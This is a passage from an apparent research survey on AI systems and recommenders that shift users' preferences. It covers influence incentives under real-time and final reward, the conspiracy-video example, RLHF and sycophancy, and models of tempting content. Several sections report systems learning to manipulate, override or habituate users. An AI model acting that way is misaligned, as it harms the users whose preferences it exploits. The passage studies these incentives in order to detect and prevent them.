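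These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a mild condition. The paper also gives qualitative arguments for its conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. For example, an account of someone's biases would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The sign-reversal result does not depend on this conjecture.

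Learners therefore need assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as rational, that observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People often agree when they judge what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. One is probably that forcing heroin on someone overrides what that person wants.

Information about how someone reached a decision might also help. The paper describes a poker player who calls a bet, either because she wants the money or because she wants to flatter her opponent by losing to him. If she worked out from the cards that she would probably win, she wants the money. If she inferred from his confident manner that she would probably lose, and called anyway, her aim is to flatter him. But to use this on real people, a learner would need to know what the processes in their brains represent.

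An appendix returns to systems that can override a person's behaviour so that they pursue a new goal of the system's choosing. Suppose the system assigns a 5% probability to this new goal being what the person really wants. In a made-up example, leaving the person alone scores 0.50, while overriding them scores 1 for the new goal and 0.48 for the original one. Overriding is then worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.506, which is more than 0.50, so the system overrides. A small doubt about what the person wants is enough to cause this if the new goal is easy to satisfy and pursuing it barely lowers the score for the original goal.

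The authors propose to detect such overriding by checking whether the system has put people in situations where their behaviour serves their original reward function badly. They admit that this measure has no natural zero, since failing to make someone perfectly rational would also count as overriding them. By the same logic, a system that was sure Alice's real goal was the diet would gain by taking away her dinner choices.

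### Choosing a common scale

Designers could instead choose a normalisation openly. Armstrong studied several with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison* presents them. *Min-max* rescales each preference so that the gap between the worst and best policies is 1. *Mean-max* rescales it so that the gap between a random policy and the best one is 1.

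Min-max and mean-max can lead to different recommendations. Suppose the assistant gives Alice's burger preference a weight of 55% and her diet 45%, and a dinner scores 10 on the preference it satisfies and 0 on the other. With one burger and one salad on the menu, both rules recommend the burger. If a second restaurant adds an identical salad, min-max still recommends the burger, by 0.55 to 0.45, but mean-max recommends a salad, by 1.35 to 0.83. This is because a random choice now satisfies the diet two times in three, which shrinks the gap between the diet's average and best scores, and mean-max gives a preference more weight when that gap is smaller.

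Armstrong reports that no rule was clearly better than the others in every way. Min-max had the best formal properties, though he found it odd that the worst possible outcome should matter. He preferred the idea behind mean-max, but conceded in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* that "random policy" is not well defined.

If designers applied min-max separately to what the assistant could achieve after each of Alice's answers, both goals would be worth at most 1, so neither would be easier to satisfy. The assistant would then have no reason to steer her toward burgers or to avoid doing so, and a small difference in delivery costs could determine whether it did.

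*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets most of these rules as measures of how much a person would give up, going by one preference alone, to move from one outcome to another. A commenter on the earlier post suggested using real money and giving a dollar the same value under every preference, but warned that this could give strange results for preferences under which money doesn't matter. Another problem is that Alice would probably offer more for a burger at seven than on Sunday morning.

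Systems that maximise engagement avoid the puzzle because their designers have already imposed a scale. Carroll and colleagues note in a footnote that the conflict in one of their examples depends on the reward values they chose. A video app's designers, by contrast, can take their values from a log. If Alice watches 40 minutes of burger reviews on evenings when she has a craving and 15 minutes of cooking lessons when she doesn't, the craving is worth 25 minutes more to the app. Those minutes may be a poor measure of what either evening is worth to her, but they give both wants the same unit and the same zero, so nobody can subtract 1,000 minutes from the evenings with a craving without falsifying the log.

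## Theory: preferences that change during use, and how far ahead the system plans

A video app that logs viewing time can add up the minutes Alice watches over many evenings. But the app's own videos change what she likes along the way, so the total combines viewing under her earlier and later preferences. Carroll and colleagues model this situation to find out when a system can raise its score by changing the preferences of the person whose reactions determine that score.

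### A decision problem in which the scoring changes

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues define a *Dynamic Reward MDP*, which has a family of reward functions, R_θ, instead of one. The label θ stands for the person's *cognitive state*, meaning anything about the person that affects how they evaluate what happens. The transition rule is

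T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

the probability that action a, in world state s and with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′. One action can therefore change both Alice's dinner and how she judges dinners.

Each dinner now has a score for every state of mind she could be in, and the designers must decide which score counts. They still have to make this choice if they treat her state of mind as a fact about the world and write a single reward function that depends on it. The most natural function of that kind scores each dinner by her state of mind when she eats it, which already selects one of the possible scores.

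A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Alice's problem is ambiguous if ordering burgers is the best policy by the reward function she has when hungry, and refusing them is the best policy by the one she has on Sunday.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare a policy π with π₀, the policy of doing nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequences of cognitive states they might pass through:

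P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀).

An objective creates an influence incentive only if all of its optimal policies change the sequence.

This definition is broader than earlier ones, which were about whether a system could gain by controlling the person's preferences directly. It also covers side effects, so a system rewarded only for acting at random has an influence incentive if random actions happen to change people's preferences. Preventing a change counts as influence too. If Alice would have tired of burgers by June on her own, an assistant that keeps her keen on them has influenced her.

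The cognitive state also includes moods, beliefs and hunger, because current methods of learning rewards from feedback don't separate these from preferences. Carroll and colleagues think a change in belief or appetite generally shouldn't count as a change in reward, but they doubt that designers can reliably filter out such changes. So in their model, a picture of fries that makes Alice hungry can count as influence even if her underlying preferences stay the same.

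Doing nothing is also hard to define for some systems. Social media researchers have compared a platform's feed with a reverse-chronological feed, random recommendations, and no platform at all. *Constructive Alignment* also measures influence against a baseline, and adds that the appropriate baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts him in an "influenced" state at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. He scores the system's actions as follows.

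| Bob's state of mind | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

The best policy under his natural reward function is never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, but under his influenced one it is always to show them. The problem is therefore normatively ambiguous.

One way to settle it is *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the state of mind Bob is in at that step:

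U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the steps t from 0 to H − 1,

where H is the planning horizon. The first conspiracy video reaches the natural Bob and scores −100. Each later one reaches the influenced Bob and scores 100.

| Planning horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

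When the system plans three or more steps ahead, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The natural Bob's reward function would give ten steps of this a score of −1,000, but the total uses that function only for the first step.

A defender of real-time reward could accept this result because, if the numbers are right, Bob loses 100 once and gains far more afterwards. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument assumes designers can add up a person's welfare over time and compare scores given in different states of mind, and philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

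The defender might also say that if the natural Bob really objected to his conversion, he would have given it a lower score. Over ten steps, anything below −800 would be enough to prevent it. But the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to bring the conversion back, and the natural Bob could lower his again. This escalation has no stopping point, and Carroll and colleagues compare it to strategic voting.

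The problem with comparing scores is clearest in another of their examples, which isn't normatively ambiguous because the person prefers the system to do nothing in both states. The person scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0 in the original state, and at 25 and 20 in the influenced state. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favors a policy that the person would reject in either state.

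The two reward functions differ only by a constant of 20. That constant matters here, as it did for Armstrong's learners, because the system can affect which reward function applies. If Alice gives everything higher ratings when she is slightly drunk, an assistant that maximises her ratings has a reason to suggest wine.

The paper's appendix reuses Bob's numbers in an example that can support the opposite intuition. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. When tired, she doesn't want nudges and scores them at −100. Once energized, she scores them at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would disapprove of converting Bob but approve of nudging Diana, although the two problems are mathematically identical. A formula that uses only the rewards and transitions must treat them alike, so designers would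 have to add the information that distinguishes them.

### Judging everything from the end

*Final reward* scores every step by the state of mind the person has at the end:

U = Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the same steps.

The usual reason for judging earlier events by a person's later preferences is that people refine their judgements over time. An adult may be glad of piano lessons that they hated as a child. But when the system can shape the final judgement, the total doesn't count the person's earlier objections. With a horizon of one step, showing Bob a conspiracy theory scores 100, because he is already a believer when he judges it, and doing nothing scores 10. Over ten steps, the totals are 1,000 and 100.

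Under real-time reward, influencing Bob brought no net gain for the first two steps because he initially objected. Under final reward, the gain is immediate. The child who chose a career by choosing which parent to ask had a similar incentive, because the whole history was scored by the goal held at the end. An assistant that maximizes final reward could override Alice's diet for months without losing any reward, as long as she was happy about it by the last day.

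### A condition under which influence pays

Bob's case might depend on its particular numbers, so Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about real-time reward (Theorem 1). It covers problems with a finite number of states, deterministic outcomes and exactly two reward functions, θ₀ and θ₁. The person starts with θ₀ and switches to θ₁ only if the system takes a particular influencing action. After switching, the person can never return to θ₀.

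Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s₁ the state just after the influencing action. The theorem requires some policy π for which

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where ε is a positive number and the maximum covers all policies π′ that never influence the person. If this holds, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

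If the changed person yields a higher average score than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will change them. The proof compares a fixed loss with a gain that grows with the horizon, so the gain eventually exceeds any finite loss. Suppose Bob's conversion were permanent. Influencing him would lower the score by 110 at the first step, the difference between 10 and −100, and raise it by 90 at every later step. Even if he hated the first video so much that he scored it at −10,000, converting him would still give a higher total at a horizon of 113 steps.

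*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the Dynamic Reward MDP as extending an earlier analysis of recommenders, which gain by shifting users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. In the theorem, a preference is easier to satisfy if its long-run average score is higher, and that depends on how the scores are scaled. The new preference may be a better one. The same inequality would lead a trainer to make Diana permanently energetic.

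### People who switch back

The theorem's conditions fit a permanent change in preferences better than inner conflict. Even Bob doesn't meet them, since he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing. Influencing him still benefits the system because it can keep showing him videos, which he enjoys once he is influenced.

Influencing Bob would yield less reward than doing nothing if each conversion wore off quickly. Suppose he enjoyed one conspiracy video and then returned to his natural state whatever the system did. Every 100 would then follow a −100, for an average of 0 per step, compared with 10 for doing nothing. If each conversion lasted for two videos, the average would be about 33, and influence would again yield more. The reasoning behind the theorem should extend to such cases if the average includes the reward lost in winning the person back, but Carroll and colleagues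 do not prove this.

Alice's case also differs from the theorem's setting. The theorem compares influence with policies under which the second reward function never appears, but Alice's preferences already alternate between burgers and the diet because she gets hungry in the evening, whatever her assistant does. For her, an influence incentive would be a reason for the assistant to change how often each state occurs or how long it lasts. The theorem does not establish when such a reason exists.

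A hypothetical example based on the cooking game *Overcooked* is closer to her situation. A person and a robot make soup together, and each soup needs three onions and one plate. The person gets a bonus of θ for each onion they deliver and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a task makes them like it more: each onion moves θ halfway toward 1, and each plate halves it. Their preference can therefore shift back toward plates whenever they deliver one.

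Suppose the person starts at θ = 0 and enjoys only delivering plates, which earns a bonus of 1 per soup. The robot can physically block the plates until the person gives up and carries onions. The three onions for the first soup then earn 0, 0.5 and 0.75, for a total of 1.25, and the bonus approaches 3 per soup as the person comes to love carrying them. Under real-time reward, the robot gains by blocking the plates and strengthening the preference for onions, because each soup gives the person three chances to carry an onion and only one to deliver a plate.

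In this example, repetition alone changes what the person likes, without any persuasion. An assistant could change Alice's preferences in the same way by making salads slow to order. However, Carroll and colleagues chose this rule of habit formation for their example and did not measure it in players.

### How far ahead the system plans

In Bob's case, planning only one or two steps ahead removes the incentive that real-time reward creates. Some researchers have therefore recommended keeping systems *myopic*, so that they consider only the immediate reward. Others have found incentives to influence users even in systems that plan a single step ahead, or have suggested that planning further ahead could remove some of these incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating the effects that a longer planning horizon can have.

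A longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If talking Alice out of her diet takes five conversations, an assistant trained on one conversation at a time can't carry out the whole plan during training, so it can't learn that the plan works. Influence that needs only one conversation is possible at any horizon.

A longer horizon also allows more time for the gains from influencing a person to outweigh the initial loss. The system could convert Bob in a single step, but this was worthwhile only if it planned at least three steps ahead.

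But a system that plans further ahead can also avoid harm that a short-sighted one would miss. The paper's example is clickbait, which gets more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose a trusting user gives clickbait a score of 10 and solid news a score of 6, while a disillusioned user gives everything a score of 1. A system that plans one step ahead serves clickbait, and its total score over ten steps is 10 + 9 = 19, compared with 60 for serving only news. A system that plans two steps ahead compares starting with clickbait (10 + 1) with serving news and then clickbait (6 + 10), so it begins with news.

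The 10 in that second sum comes from serving clickbait at the last step, when there are no later rewards to lose. If the user's session ends there, this is the best plan. A system that makes a new two-step plan after every recommendation never carries out the second step, so it keeps serving news. "Planning horizon" can mean either the length of an episode or how far ahead the system looks each time it plans, and the two can lead to different behaviour.

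Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for a recommender to learn to create addictive habits. They offer this as a hypothetical and leave open whether real recommenders discover such strategies.

Even for a single kind of influence, the incentive can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of their constructed examples, the system must spend two steps influencing the person, earning −10 each time, before the person's reward function changes. It then earns 9 on the next step and 1 less each step after that, as the benefit wears off. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence is best only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who found this problem at a horizon of 10 could remove it by shortening the horizon to 5 or lengthening it to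 16, but the problem would remain at 12.

Designers may also misjudge how far ahead their system effectively plans. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that choose one item at a time based on its predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as total viewing time in a session, which YouTube used in 2016. Suppose such a recommender shows Alice a burger video because similar users stayed for 40 minutes after seeing one. Those 40 minutes depended partly on what the recommender showed those users next.

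When engineers retrain the predictor on the results of its own recommendations, it learns the long-term value of each item under the current policy. Choosing the item with the highest value then improves the policy, and the cycle repeats. In reinforcement learning, this standard procedure is called policy iteration. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges to the same policy as explicit long-term planning. Real recommenders may fall short because their predictions contain errors, their users change for other reasons, and they filter and reorder items to add variety. But a system that picks one video at a time may still have the same incentives as one that plans far ahead.

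### Which objectives current training resembles

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise real-time reward. When engagement is the reward, each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Total engagement includes clicks from every state of mind the user passes through, including any that the recommender produced. They note that most recommenders in use at the time optimised only immediate engagement, so this description better fits systems that plan ahead.

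They compare final reward with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train language models. Annotators compare responses, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the separate model scores highly. Annotators judge a response after reading all of it, so it may already have affected them. It's as if Alice rated her assistant's dinner advice just after the assistant had soothed her worries.

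This comparison depends on what counts as a step. If each step is one token (a word or part of a word), the annotator's judgement comes after many steps and resembles final reward. If each step is a whole response, RLHF usually optimises one response at a time and resembles a myopic objective. The paper concedes that the first reading stretches the idea of preference change, because it assumes each extra token can change what the annotator prefers. The first reading also requires annotators to begin every response in the same state of mind.

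Both comparisons rest on further simplifications. The system's data must reveal the person's cognitive state, people must change in the same ways, and training must cover the people and situations the system will later encounter. A recommender with a long viewing history may come fairly close to meeting the first condition. An annotator who judges somebody else's conversation leaves much less evidence of their own cognitive state. If the conditions fail, the system learns a blend of judgements from different people and states of mind. Carroll and colleagues expect such a blend to create influence incentives too, and consider their simplified comparisons favorable to current methods.

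For chatbots, the person who gives the feedback is also different from the person who later uses the system. RLHF rewards a model for affecting annotators' judgements of its responses. What it learns could carry over to its conversations with Alice, but training never rewarded or penalized changes in her preferences.

Carroll and colleagues point to clickbait and *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them, as behaviour to expect under their framework. Sycophancy is weak evidence that training rewards systems for changing people, because a flattering answer can win an annotator's approval without changing what the annotator wants.

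## Theory: recommenders serving users with two selves

Economists and computer scientists have built several models of how a video app can favour a user's impulsive side or reflective side. Most of these models hold both sides' preferences fixed, so one side wins because the app serves it more often. In such a model, Alice's reflective side still prefers cooking lessons after she spends a whole evening watching burger reviews.

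Fixed preferences largely remove the influence incentive that Carroll and colleagues define, although their definition is so broad that a switch of control from one side to the other might count as influence. The app still has a problem of inference, because it learns from Alice's behaviour and her impulsive side produces much of it.

### Longer sessions with less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, and the host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl. The platform in their model aims to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay, so any harm comes from misreading what they want.

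In the model, a user watches one item after another. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side, which wants to continue after each one with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Meanwhile, each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive side, and when it does, the user starts the next item before the reflective side can intervene. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. The averages for a session are

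items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the reflective side = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items that the reflective side wants. The second covers the items it sits through afterwards, until one fails to tempt the impulsive side. Each of these later items lengthens the session by one and lowers the benefit by W. The reflective side foresees this and stays away from the platform if the expected benefit is negative.

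Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness rises, the platform sees sessions grow longer until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit. In this example, that level is 10/11, and the user watches 15 items.

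If p is 0 and q rises to 8/9, the user again watches nine items on average, but the benefit is 18 instead of 6. The platform can't tell from the average session length which case it has produced.

Appealing to the impulsive side can also help the reflective one. Suppose content gets better as it gets more moreish, so that v equals 3 + p. The benefit then peaks at 11.5, when p is about 0.55. A platform that maximises viewing still raises p past this point to about 0.94, where the benefit is zero again.

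Even a user with no impulsive side could watch too much, because a long series of instructional videos might keep them on the platform when one short video would have taught them the same thing. The paper proves that if the content that maximises viewing is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish or holds the reflective side's interest for longer while giving that side less value per item.

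Design choices also shift control between the two sides. A reminder to take a break gives the reflective side a chance to leave, and autoplay takes that chance away. If many users leave right after a reminder, the platform can infer that its content is probably moreish. The number of options on a menu matters too. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of catching Alice's impulsive side, five together have a 67% chance.

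All of these results rest on the assumption that the reflective side's preferences are the user's actual ones, a view Kleinberg and colleagues adopt openly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that learners need normative assumptions of this kind.

### Recommending what the user will actually choose

A platform that accepted this assumption might try to recommend whatever the reflective side values most. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) use a story about one of their own DVD rentals to explain why this can fail. The author's first Netflix order was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours. The author returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

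Their model gives each item two values for each user. *Enrichment* is what the user gets from consuming it, and *temptation* is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score,

w × enrichment + (1 − w) × temptation,

where w is the weight that the user gives to enrichment when choosing. There is always an outside option too, such as another app, a book or sleep. Suppose Alice's w is 0.25 and her options this evening are as follows.

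| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Street-food travel show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Burger reviews | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Browsing a delivery app (outside option) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

A recommender that ranks by enrichment offers the documentary, but Alice browses the delivery app instead and gains nothing. One that relies on her past choices offers burger reviews, and she gains 1. The recommender that Anwar and colleagues propose maximises the enrichment of what she actually consumes, so it offers the travel show, and she gains 5. It must leave out the burger reviews, because she would pick them instead. In standard theory, an extra recommendation does no harm because the user can ignore it, but in this model there is no limit to the harm it can do.

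The best recommendation also depends on what Alice would otherwise do. Suppose her outside option is cooking dinner with her sister, with an enrichment of 9, a temptation of 1 and a choice score of 3. Every item on the platform would draw her away from something better, so the recommender should offer something dull or nothing at all. The paper gives the example of a student who should be preparing for an exam. An informational video about language models might send the student back to work, but cat videos would not.

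Anwar and colleagues prove that if a platform knows every value except which outside option the user currently has, its best plan overall is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment for that round. The proof assumes that preferences stay fixed, because it rearranges items between rounds. If a burger review tonight made Alice hungrier for burgers tomorrow, the order would matter and the platform would have to plan ahead.

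Real platforms have to estimate these values. The paper's method assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one. Suppose Alice's weight on enrichment is 0.75 when rating and 0.25 when choosing. If the documentary has a rating score of 6.5 and a choice score of 3.5, its enrichment must be 8 and its temptation 2. The platform must also estimate the two weights and survey users about how enriching their outside options are. The assumption about ratings seems plausible for films that people review the next day, but less so for a thumbs-up that Alice gives at seven in the evening while still hungry.

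In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the proposed recommender gave users more enrichment than four alternatives did, even when it had to estimate the values. Recommending by clicks beat recommending by ratings when users' outside options were worse than the platform, because it kept users away from those options. Anwar and colleagues also used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but the site doesn't record which films it offered to whom, so they simulated the offers and generated users' later choices from their own model. These tests show that the method works on people who behave as it assumes, but not whether real viewers behave that way.

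### Can the reflective side train the algorithm?

In the models so far, the user's reflective side can do little except stay or leave. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies whether that side can teach the algorithm to offer something better. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to engage with each item, and the impulsive side decides for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and updates its estimate of the user's type based on whether the user engages.

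Shirali treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which one party commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best response. Here the users commit first, and the algorithm, which has abundant data on how each type of user behaves, responds.

Take two kinds of content. Item a is tempting, like burger reviews, and item b is what Alice's reflective side prefers, like cooking lessons. Let α(a) and α(b) be the rates at which her impulsive side loses interest, so that she stays for 1/α(a) minutes with a and 1/α(b) minutes with b on average. She always engages with b, and she engages with a with probability f. Recommending a then earns the algorithm f/α(a) minutes on average, and recommending b earns it 1/α(b). The algorithm does better with b if

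f/α(a) < 1/α(b), which means f < α(a)/α(b).

If burger reviews hold Alice for 10 minutes and cooking lessons for 5, the algorithm favors cooking lessons only when she accepts fewer than half of the burger reviews it recommends. If she accepts 40%, burger reviews average 4 minutes per recommendation, which is less than 5. If she accepts 60%, they average 6, so she gives up some viewing without changing what the algorithm favors.

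### Other users in the way

That calculation assumes that the algorithm knows Alice's type. At the start of a session it has only a prior, which depends on everyone else. Suppose it considers only the next item, all users of Alice's type refuse every burger review, and all other users watch whatever they are shown. Cooking lessons then get 5 minutes from everyone, while burger reviews get 10 minutes from the other users and nothing from Alice's type. The algorithm opens with cooking lessons only if Alice's type makes up more than half of users. If the other users refuse cooking lessons, her type must make up more than two thirds.

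Shirali shows that the algorithm's best response works like a weighted vote. It recommends a if the sum of share × h over all types is at least zero, where each type's vote is

h = (1 − γ) × [f(a)/α(a) − f(b)/α(b)] / [(1 − γf(a)) × (1 − γf(b))].

Here f(a) and f(b) are the type's probabilities of engaging with each item, and γ is the weight the algorithm gives each next step relative to the current one. Foresight can make the algorithm's choice harder to change. If γ is 0.9 and the other users again watch everything, Alice's type needs to make up more than ten elevenths of users. The algorithm risks at most one refusal by opening with a burger review, and that refusal identifies her type. Everybody accepts a cooking lesson, so opening with one doesn't distinguish the types.

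If Alice's type has enough weight to change the algorithm's choice, a range of acceptance rates for burger reviews will make it open with cooking lessons, and any rate in that range is an equilibrium. She then never has to refuse anything, because the algorithm never offers her a burger review.

In this model, a user's type is their intention for one session, so the same person can be one type today and another tomorrow. In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. When they relax later, they want the singer's songs. If an app took its prior from Alice's history, her burger evenings would lower its estimate that she wanted cooking lessons, even on the evenings when she did.

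### The critical horizon

When Alice's type is too small a group to swing the vote, the algorithm opens with a burger review, and she has to decide whether refusing it is worthwhile. Say that a burger review is worth r(a) to her reflective side and a cooking lesson is worth r(b). She multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor of δ, which is less than 1. If she accepts, the algorithm keeps offering burger reviews, and she gets r(a) at every step. If she refuses, she gets nothing now, but the algorithm switches to cooking lessons, and she gets r(b) at every later step. Adding up the discounted values, refusing is better if

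δ × r(b) > r(a).

Shirali restates this in terms of Alice's effective horizon, 1/(1 − δ), which is roughly the number of steps that she takes into account. This is her own foresight, not the planning horizon of the system. She refuses only if her effective horizon exceeds the critical horizon,

r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)).

If a cooking lesson is worth 10 and a burger review 8, the critical horizon is 5 steps. With an effective horizon of 4, Alice accepts every burger review. Over 50 recommendations she gets a total value of 400, but refusing the first one would have given her 490. The gap grows for as long as she uses the app.

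Shirali describes a user below the critical horizon as aligned to the algorithm's objective. Her preferences have not changed, and she still values a cooking lesson at 10. But she accepts burger reviews as reliably as a real fan does, so the algorithm's record of what she accepted and refused no longer distinguishes her from one.

The critical horizon measures how much foresight a user needs in order to steer, not how much she stands to lose. If a burger review were worth 9.9, the critical horizon would be 100 steps, but Alice would lose only 0.1 per step. The formula also doesn't depend on how long burger reviews hold her attention. That duration affects whether her type can change the outcome of the vote, but once it can't, only the two rewards and her patience matter.

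### A button that costs something

When Alice refuses a burger review, she reveals her type but also misses the video. Shirali proposes letting users reveal their type separately by making a small visible effort c, such as an extra click on a button that signals disinterest. Alice can then watch some burger reviews without being mistaken for a fan. She still has to accept fewer than half of them, because even an algorithm that had identified her type with certainty would keep offering burger reviews if they kept her engaged for longer on average.

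With the button, and if c is small enough, the critical horizon falls to

[r(b) − r(a) × α(a)/α(b) + c] / (r(b) − r(a)).

If a click takes Alice 1 unit of effort, the button shortens the critical horizon from 5 steps to 3.5. Her effective horizon is 4, so she would steer the algorithm instead of giving in to it. If a click took 4 units, the button would not shorten the critical horizon at all. The button also helps less as the tempting content becomes more gripping. If burger reviews held her for 50 minutes, she could accept only one in ten, and even a nearly effortless click would lower the critical horizon only to about 4.6.

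These results require Alice to know what each kind of video is worth to her and to stick to her strategy. Her reflective side must also have full control over whether she starts watching, a condition that the naive diner in the model by Evans and colleagues would not meet. The model would still apply with autoplay, because Shirali counts a whole run of autoplayed videos as one engagement. But autoplay would make that engagement longer and so lower the share of burger reviews that Alice can safely accept.

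The same analysis could apply to chatbots. Shirali suggests that a therapy chatbot might prolong conversations by offering emotional validation, even if this delays progress. The client's reflective side would then have to turn down some comforting sessions to get more useful ones.

### Return visits as a sign of benefit

Users would not need to train the algorithm if it could measure their benefit another way. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at how many people use a platform and how often. If sessions grow longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish, because the reflective side has more influence over opening the app than over continuing to scroll.

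Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, turn this idea into a method. They model each user's visits as a Hawkes process, in which every visit temporarily raises the chance of another. The visit rate at any moment is a base rate plus, for each past visit,

A₁β₁e^(−β₁d) + A₂β₂e^(−β₂d),

where d is the number of days since that visit. The first term is the impulsive pull and the second is the effect of real benefit. A₁ and A₂ are the average numbers of further visits that each directly triggers, and they depend on what the user saw. The key assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂, so the impulsive pull fades faster.

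Suppose A₁ and A₂ are both 0.3, β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 0.1. Just after a visit, the impulsive pull adds 0.3 visits per day and the benefit adds 0.03. A week later, the pull adds 0.0003 and the benefit adds 0.015. So visits soon after a session mostly reflect impulse, and later ones mostly reflect benefit. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a platform can recover both parts from the timing of visits and the content of past sessions. In their experiments on synthetic data, recommending by estimated benefit served users much better than maximising engagement did.

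However, the proof only separates a fast effect from a slow one. Calling the slow effect "benefit" is an extra assumption, because some benefits don't bring users back to the app. If Alice found a lentil recipe and happily cooked it for a month, she might not open the app at all in that time, and the method would give the recipe little credit.

Habit is a more serious problem because it creates the opposite error. A habit can bring someone back for months after the content has stopped being useful, so its effect on visits fades slowly, which the method counts as a sign of benefit. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, in which people's visits may no longer depend on how good their experiences are. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat users as static, and note that recent studies of social media users suggest habit formation may play a major part in overuse.

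The simulated users in Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, each combine a planning system with a habit system that learns from past rewards. When the recommender maximised engagement, most users in the group for whom most content was addictive settled into compulsive use. Users in the group for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform for healthier activities. Livella and colleagues did not test return visits as a measure of benefit, but given this pattern, the measure would wrongly rank the first group as benefiting more than the second.

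A platform that optimised for lasting return visits might therefore gain by building habits. Its recommendations would then change the user's later behaviour instead of just serving one of two fixed sides. These models leave out that kind of change in the user's reward function. Surveys could provide a check, because a user who opens the app every night out of habit can still report that the evenings were wasted. But surveys yield far less data than visits, and Alice's answers would still depend on when the app asked.

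## Simulations: what trained systems do to simulated users

Most of the recommender models above keep each side of a user fixed. A simulation can let the user's preferences change while the system learns. Researchers write rules for how simulated users choose and change, train a system on those users, and see what the users come to prefer. They can read these preferences exactly, which nobody can do with real people. But because the researchers wrote the rules, a simulation can show what a system learns to do under those rules, but not how closely the simulated world resembles the real one.

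### Moving users to where they are predictable

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents each user's preference and each item of content as a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so a perfect match is worth 1 and an item in the opposite direction is worth −1. Users' preferences start near 130°. At each step, the recommender offers a mix of content, the user picks an item, and the user's preference then moves.

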